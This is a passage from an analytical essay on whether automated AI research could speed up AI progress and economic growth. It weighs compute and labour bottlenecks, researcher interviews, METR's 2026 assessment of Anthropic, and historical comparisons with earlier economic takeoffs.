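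This is his best argument against a strict need for large experiments, though it would be stronger if total compute had not been growing at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that algorithms improved training efficiency by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. Some improvements therefore seem to help only on larger machines, and researchers with fixed hardware might run out of improvements. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that companies may have found methods for large machines because they expected to have them and looked for methods that suited them. With fixed hardware, they might have looked for different methods.

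Davidson also considers it implausible that, with compute fixed, unlimited numbers of brilliant researchers would make progress less than ten times faster. They could design better experiments, run them at smaller scales and stop them as soon as the result was clear. They could also work on improvements that need little compute, such as better prompts and tools. The compute objection succeeds only if none of these approaches works. However, Davidson and Houlden warn that improvements made after training may have strongly diminishing returns if the underlying model stays the same.

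Davidson concludes that p is probably between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year. Effective compute is the amount of hardware that would have been needed to get the same result with the old software. He calls his numbers very tentative.

### What five AI researchers expected

In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee. Each copy would have the same skills as the person but think 30 times faster, so the company would have 900 times as much research labour. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports their answers. The table shows how long they thought the company would need to make a given amount of normal progress.

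| Researcher | Normal progress (years) | Time with automation (years) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 | 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.3 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 to 4 | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 to 2 | 5 to 10 |

Most of them named the time and compute for experiments as the main constraint. One said his company already had a backlog of experiments waiting to run. Another warned that some techniques work only in large models. Training on human feedback, for example, improves GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not have improved GPT-2.

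The researchers disagreed even more about the details. One thought that running experiments at the smallest useful scale would speed them up by 5 per cent, while another said tenfold. Estimates of the speed-up from better allocation of staff and chips ranged from 5 per cent to a hundredfold. Researcher 4 expected progress to start fast and then slow down, while researchers 1 and 5 expected the speed-up to grow.

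These answers do not quite fit the forecasting question, because the scenario let compute keep growing at its usual rate and gave the AI copies additional compute to run on. If half of normal progress comes from software and the other half continues unchanged, doubling the overall rate of progress requires software to improve three times as fast, and a twentyfold speed-up requires it to improve 39 times as fast. In the formula with equal weights, a threefold software speed-up implies a p of about −0.6, while a 39-fold speed-up is more than the formula allows even at p = 0. The interviews are therefore compatible with both a low ceiling and no ceiling. The interviewers found the five participants through their own contacts and think the group mainly represents researchers who expect fast progress.

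Davidson and Houlden combined the interviews with other surveys and calculations to estimate that full automation would initially speed up software progress by 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. They then simulated later progress, assuming that p is 0 and that software could still improve by a factor of between a million and ten million billion before reaching its limits. They conclude that there is a 60 per cent chance of at least three years of normal progress, from hardware and software together, within one year, and a 20 per cent chance of ten years of progress in one year. Assuming that p is 0 makes these results more optimistic than Davidson's own range for p would suggest, but the simulation also leaves out the new chips that companies would keep buying.

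### Can a million researchers work at the same time?

Even with enough compute, extra researchers may duplicate each other's work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that two identical factories make twice as many robots as one, but two teams that write the same paper have produced only one paper. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

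Most models allow for some duplicated work, but they still assume that enough researchers could produce any rate of progress. Trammell thinks this is implausible. No number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it before they can plan the next. An AI training run also consists of steps that depend on earlier ones, and more chips allow more runs at once but don't necessarily make each run much shorter. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.

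Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research can usefully happen at once. Better tools can raise this limit, such as Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate the work of many AI systems. If the limit rises as fast as the number of automated researchers, the standard models still hold. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later. If it rises more slowly still, automation may raise the rate of progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

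Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because they can share code and records without years of training. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together. He expects developers to make AI teams more varied eventually, but nobody has measured how quickly the limit on parallel work can rise.

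Long training runs would not necessarily stop progress from accelerating either. In an example from Forethought, software makes training 30 times more efficient. A company could use part of that gain to cut a two-month run to 20 days and the rest to train with ten times as much effective compute. Progress could still speed up if each run were shorter than the last, but the company would have to give up some capability with each cut.

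### Newer estimates from 2026

Two economic models from autumn 2026 examine whether partial automation is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration, rather than assuming full automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two ways better AI helps research. Efficiency is doing more work with the same compute on tasks AI already handles, and capability is taking over tasks that only people could do before. The returns to both have to exceed 1 for the acceleration to continue. Efficiency alone would leave automated researchers waiting for people to do the remaining tasks, while capability alone would spread the same compute over more and more tasks.

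Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (margin of error 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Progress keeps accelerating in 49 per cent of the simulations. This share depends heavily on how fast efficiency has been improving, and existing estimates of that rate differ about tenfold. The share is zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest. But the model includes the compute for running automated researchers but not for their experiments. The 49 per cent estimate therefore assumes that the main objection, that limited compute for experiments would hold back progress, is wrong.

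Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. They estimate that software has to become about 15 per cent more efficient to raise the score by one point. They also assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which makes *r* equal to 1. For progress to keep accelerating on its own, each point would then have to make research at least 15 per cent more productive.

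To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that AI had made them about four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold. They think the engineers probably overstated the gain, but also that each new point is now worth more than earlier ones.

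Their threshold is as uncertain as the gain. They list another estimate in which software efficiency improves tenfold each year. If research effort still only tripled, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to roughly 7 per cent, below the gain they calculate. The same survey answers could then imply that a self-sustaining acceleration had already begun. Chan and colleagues rely on this work when they write that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold but are probably approaching it.

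### Experiments that could narrow the range

More statistics of the same kind are unlikely to settle the dispute. Over the past decade, AI companies hired more researchers, bought more chips and trained larger models all at the same time, so it is hard to tell from past data how much each contributed. An experiment could change one and hold the others fixed.

Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. This would be expensive, so they suggest replacing some of the people with AI labour. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

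The managers' answers could help estimate the weight of labour, but they would be of little use for estimating p. With equal weights, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 33 per cent faster if p is −1 and 41 per cent faster if p is 0, and no manager can judge that difference. The difference would be clear with 100 times as much labour, which would make progress twice as fast if p is −1 and ten times as fast if p is 0. A company could run that trial with AI agents, though it could not hire enough people for it.

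Trammell suggests an experiment in which researchers give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same task, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently, and measure how far each group gets in a fixed time. They could see when additional agents begin to repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools postpone that point.

But NanoGPT is tiny by current standards, so the experiment could not show whether the agents' discoveries would also work in the largest models. To find out, a company would have to let agents develop methods on small models and then try the best ones in a full-sized training run. Only a few companies have enough chips for this, and each trial would use compute that could otherwise go to their next model.

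## AI development in 2026 compared with the historical cases

By late 2026, AI systems were doing enough of the work at leading AI companies that outsiders were looking for an effect on the pace of progress. From August to October, staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, studied research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and hiring.

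### A doubled pace at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

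METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably mattered in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. Outsiders cannot check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

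Progress can also almost double in speed without automated researchers. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of 90 per cent to April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. METR's baseline begins a month before that change, so the 2026 speed-up is in addition to it.

The size of the speed-up also depends on what is measured. OpenAI has published figures on how well 13 of its models predict a fixed sample of its own code before the later stages of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that this measure has improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Test scores have not sped up nearly as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training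 with OpenAI's*, and there is no agreed explanation. Ability can improve with little change in prediction. Three successive Claude models predicted text almost equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index, because the company had improved the later stages of training.

### Faster researchers or more experiments?

If progress has doubled, Anthropic's researchers must have sped up by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much:

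1. A model's ability depends on its software and on the compute used to train it. If training compute grew at its usual rate, software must have improved two to three times as fast as before.
2. Better software comes from researchers' labour and from experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments also grew at its usual rate, labour must have sped up by the square of two to three, which is four to nine times.
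3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need still more help just to keep up the new pace. Cotra's rough total is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. This is close to Cotra's estimate, but she calls hers very uncertain, and people are poor judges of how much faster a tool has made them.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts that compute for experiments grew only at its usual rate. When AI makes it easy to think of ideas and write the code for them, a sensible company buys more compute to test them. He uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 times research compute to the power of 0.45. If both triple, progress also triples, with labour multiplying it by 1.83 and compute by 1.64. Labour then accounts for 55 per cent of the speed-up,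 and AI's share falls from METR's 80 per cent to 44 per cent.

METR's finding about training compute does not rebut his argument, because a company can run many more experiments without training larger models. His argument does assume that Anthropic could get the extra chips without paying much more for them. Anthropic would also have had little reason to run the extra experiments without AI to write the code, so one could credit them to AI as well. This attribution matters for forecasting, because if nearly half of the speed-up came through additional compute, progress will slow when the supply of chips stops keeping up. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company divides its compute, and a longer record of such figures could help settle the question.

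Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives both inputs great weight. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were then the best available, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anson Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, developers could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later.

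Yet Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true if researchers find better algorithms mainly by running experiments. Compute could then matter a great deal even when training runs stay the same size.

### Mathematics and the laboratory

AI speeds up a field more when the field needs little besides thought, as mathematics does. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). It was 17 million lines long, but he released it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann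 Hypothesis*).

A month earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. A Claude model produced the core of Anthropic's algorithm without human input, according to the company's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

Zitnik (2026) explains in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each biomedical test is slow and expensive, and its result settles only part of the question. In mathematics, by contrast, a program can produce huge numbers of candidate answers and check each at almost no cost.

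*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. Nearly half also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026). AI helps less with laboratory experiments, according to *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall). *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examined how 1,819 academic scientists used ChatGPT and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages about science.

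Suppose a biologist working on a ten-month project spends four months reading, analyzing and writing, and six months growing cells. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the project still takes 6.4 months. A mathematician who spends nine and a half months thinking and half a month checking would finish in just under a month and a half if AI sped up the thinking by the same factor.

The backlog and the number of discoveries can both grow, for example if scientists think of twice as many hypotheses and test 20 per cent more of them. AI might also help scientists choose which hypotheses to test, so that they learn more from each experiment. But the survey fits the idea that thought and experiment are complementary inputs, and that experiments soon become scarce when thought becomes abundant.

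AI research falls between these extremes. Its experiments run on computers, so automated researchers can start them without waiting for a person to do lab work. But training a leading model can take months, and companies have no equivalent of a proof checker to determine in advance whether a new method will work at that size.

### Do AI companies have what earlier societies lacked?

AI companies have more customers than Hero or Huygens found for their machines, and their growing revenue pays for more compute. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an essay on Benjamin Todd's newsletter, gives the annual revenue growth of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, as 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in early 2026. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the company's revenue rose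 47 per cent on the previous quarter, after rising 144 per cent the quarter before. At the slower rate, revenue would still grow 4.7 times in a year.

Capital is plentiful too, for now. According to the same article, Anthropic has committed to about 895 billion dollars in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, although it made an operating loss that quarter. The Dutch Republic also had cheap capital, but its investors sent it abroad once they saw few good uses for it at home. AI investors could also move their money elsewhere if revenue from customers disappointed them.

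Watt could not make a good cylinder until he had Wilkinson's boring machine. AI companies, by contrast, already employ skilled engineers, and their models now write much of the code. Anthropic reported that its code output had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. According to an analysis by Kwa, who works at METR, even instant coding could only double the amount of code if researchers spend half their time on other tasks and every project needs both kinds of work in fixed proportion. The reported increase is larger, so researchers must have found uses for code they would not have written before. They may be trying more ideas and finding good ones about as often as they used to. People remain essential, since METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself.

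The monthly reports on Cornish pumping engines let every engineer see which designs saved the most coal. AI developers have much faster tests, because a program can quickly score a model on thousands of tasks. However, these tests are becoming less useful, because once a model can do nearly every task in a test, a better model cannot score much higher. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* that evaluators are having trouble keeping up. Harder tasks that take people weeks are also slower to set and grade. Fast tests may therefore become scarce just as AI begins to take on the most important work.

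Chips are the input that is hardest to replace with research labour. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, an essay on recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself), regrets that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. METR's finding also covers only a year, which is a short time in the chip industry. Over that period, companies can use chips that suppliers have already promised them, but whether there is a shortage in 2029 depends on factories whose construction must start well before then.

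Energy should not stop individual training runs. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would then take about 0.35 petajoules, roughly a five-hundredth of the energy that England and Wales used in 1700. To finish in 90 days, a company would need about 32,000 chips and 45 megawatts of power. Running experiments and serving customers take far more energy than a single training run, and a data centre needs all its electricity in one place. Energy is therefore more likely to delay particular data centres than to run out.

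Public tolerance is the least secure input. Crowds destroyed Hargreaves's spinning jennies because they feared losing work, whereas many of today's opponents of AI fear the technology itself. In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*).

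Unlike the owners of cotton mills, some AI developers want limits too. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies agree not to pass certain levels of capability until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures for pacing development this way, though he thinks the one Pachocki proposed has drawbacks. If companies or governments adopted strict limits, progress could slow even with every other input in place.

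### Copied workers and scarce chips

The best reason to think history is a poor guide here is that the inputs Alexandria lacked now exist. Hero of Alexandria had no coal-mine owners to buy his steam engine, no cannon founders to cast a cylinder and no printers to spread his designs. An AI company does both the research and the product development, and it can sell a better model within weeks of training it. The Nobel committee's background paper *From stagnation to sustained growth* suggests that AI could strengthen the feedback between knowing why something works and knowing how to make it.

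Automated researchers can also be copied, unlike human scholars. Chaney's records contain about 900 scientists who died in the Islamic world between 800 and 1500. Each had taken years to educate, and much of his knowledge was lost when he died. A company can start another copy of a trained model whenever it has the chips to run it. The Malthusian trap also does not apply in its original form, because additional automated researchers do not need food.

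Automated researchers run on the same chips that experiments need. Suppose a company splits 1,000 chips equally between automated researchers and experiments. If it then moves 400 chips from experiments to researchers, it has 80 per cent more research labour but 80 per cent less compute for testing. In Tadepalli's formula, progress slows by a third. Similarly, more geometers would not have helped Ibn al-Haytham to dam the Nile. Even if an AI system designs a better chip, a factory still has to make it.

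Unlike farmland, chips become more plentiful every year because factories keep making them. Some algorithms help only in larger training runs, but Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects this to slow software progress only slightly. If a company compares its new methods with its old ones every few months, its compute barely grows between comparisons, so little of the measured gain can come from added compute. He is guessing about how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the data.

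So far, the people who expected chips to matter less have been more accurate. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Cotra argues that if the acceleration causes further acceleration, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year.

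One year of fast AI progress cannot show that the progress will last, just as Holland's growth in the 1590s could not show that it would continue. The Dutch Republic is a better warning for AI companies than Alexandria. It had science, printing, capital, skilled craftsmen and eager customers, but its growth still levelled off when new improvements became scarce. METR has seen no sign of strongly diminishing returns in AI research, but an observer in Amsterdam in 1600 would not have seen them in the Dutch economy either.

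### From faster AI to faster economic growth

Even if AI progress keeps accelerating, economic growth may not. Better performance in mathematics, for example, does not speed up housebuilding by the same amount. METR measured performance on well-specified tasks and considers the link to broader real-world ability uncertain.

England's economy took off as coal reduced its dependence on land. According to a 2026 argument that applies this idea to labour, AI will bring explosive growth only if it becomes a large part of the economy and its whole supply chain needs very little human labour. That labour includes designing chips, running factories, building data centres and generating electricity, as well as writing software.

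To see why the whole chain matters, suppose that 1 per cent more labour raises the chain's output by half a per cent, and that the owners increase every other input tenfold. Output rises 3.2-fold. If 1 per cent more labour raises output by only a tenth of a per cent, the same increase in other inputs raises output 7.9-fold. If the chain needs no labour at all, output rises tenfold, and the owners can reinvest it to repeat the increase without hiring anyone.

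There is little sign of such a change yet. Labour's share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s, and nobody seems to have seriously estimated labour's share in the AI supply chain. Replacing labour may also be harder than replacing land, because people do many different things. As software becomes cheap, customers may spend more of their money on health care and other services that still need people.

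A low labour share would be weaker evidence than it seems, because an input that makes up little of the cost today can still limit growth later. Suppose electricians account for 2 per cent of the cost of a data centre, and no machine can do their work. If companies try to build ten times as many data centres, they will run short of electricians long before they run short of money, and electricians' pay will rise.

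The English case also suggests that "only if" is too strong for ordinary growth. In 1860 land still mattered about half as much as it had a century earlier, yet incomes were rising steadily. Similarly, AI that replaced a good part of labour could speed up growth without making people unnecessary. But Britain's takeoff led to growth of only about 1.5 per cent a year, which is far from explosive.

Bouscasse and colleagues inferred land's falling importance from rents, and economists could use wages in a similar way to see whether labour is becoming less important. If data centres multiply and the pay of the people who build and supply them rises sharply, labour is still a bottleneck. If pay stays level while output keeps rising, AI may have begun to replace those workers, although pay would also stay level if enough young people trained as electricians.
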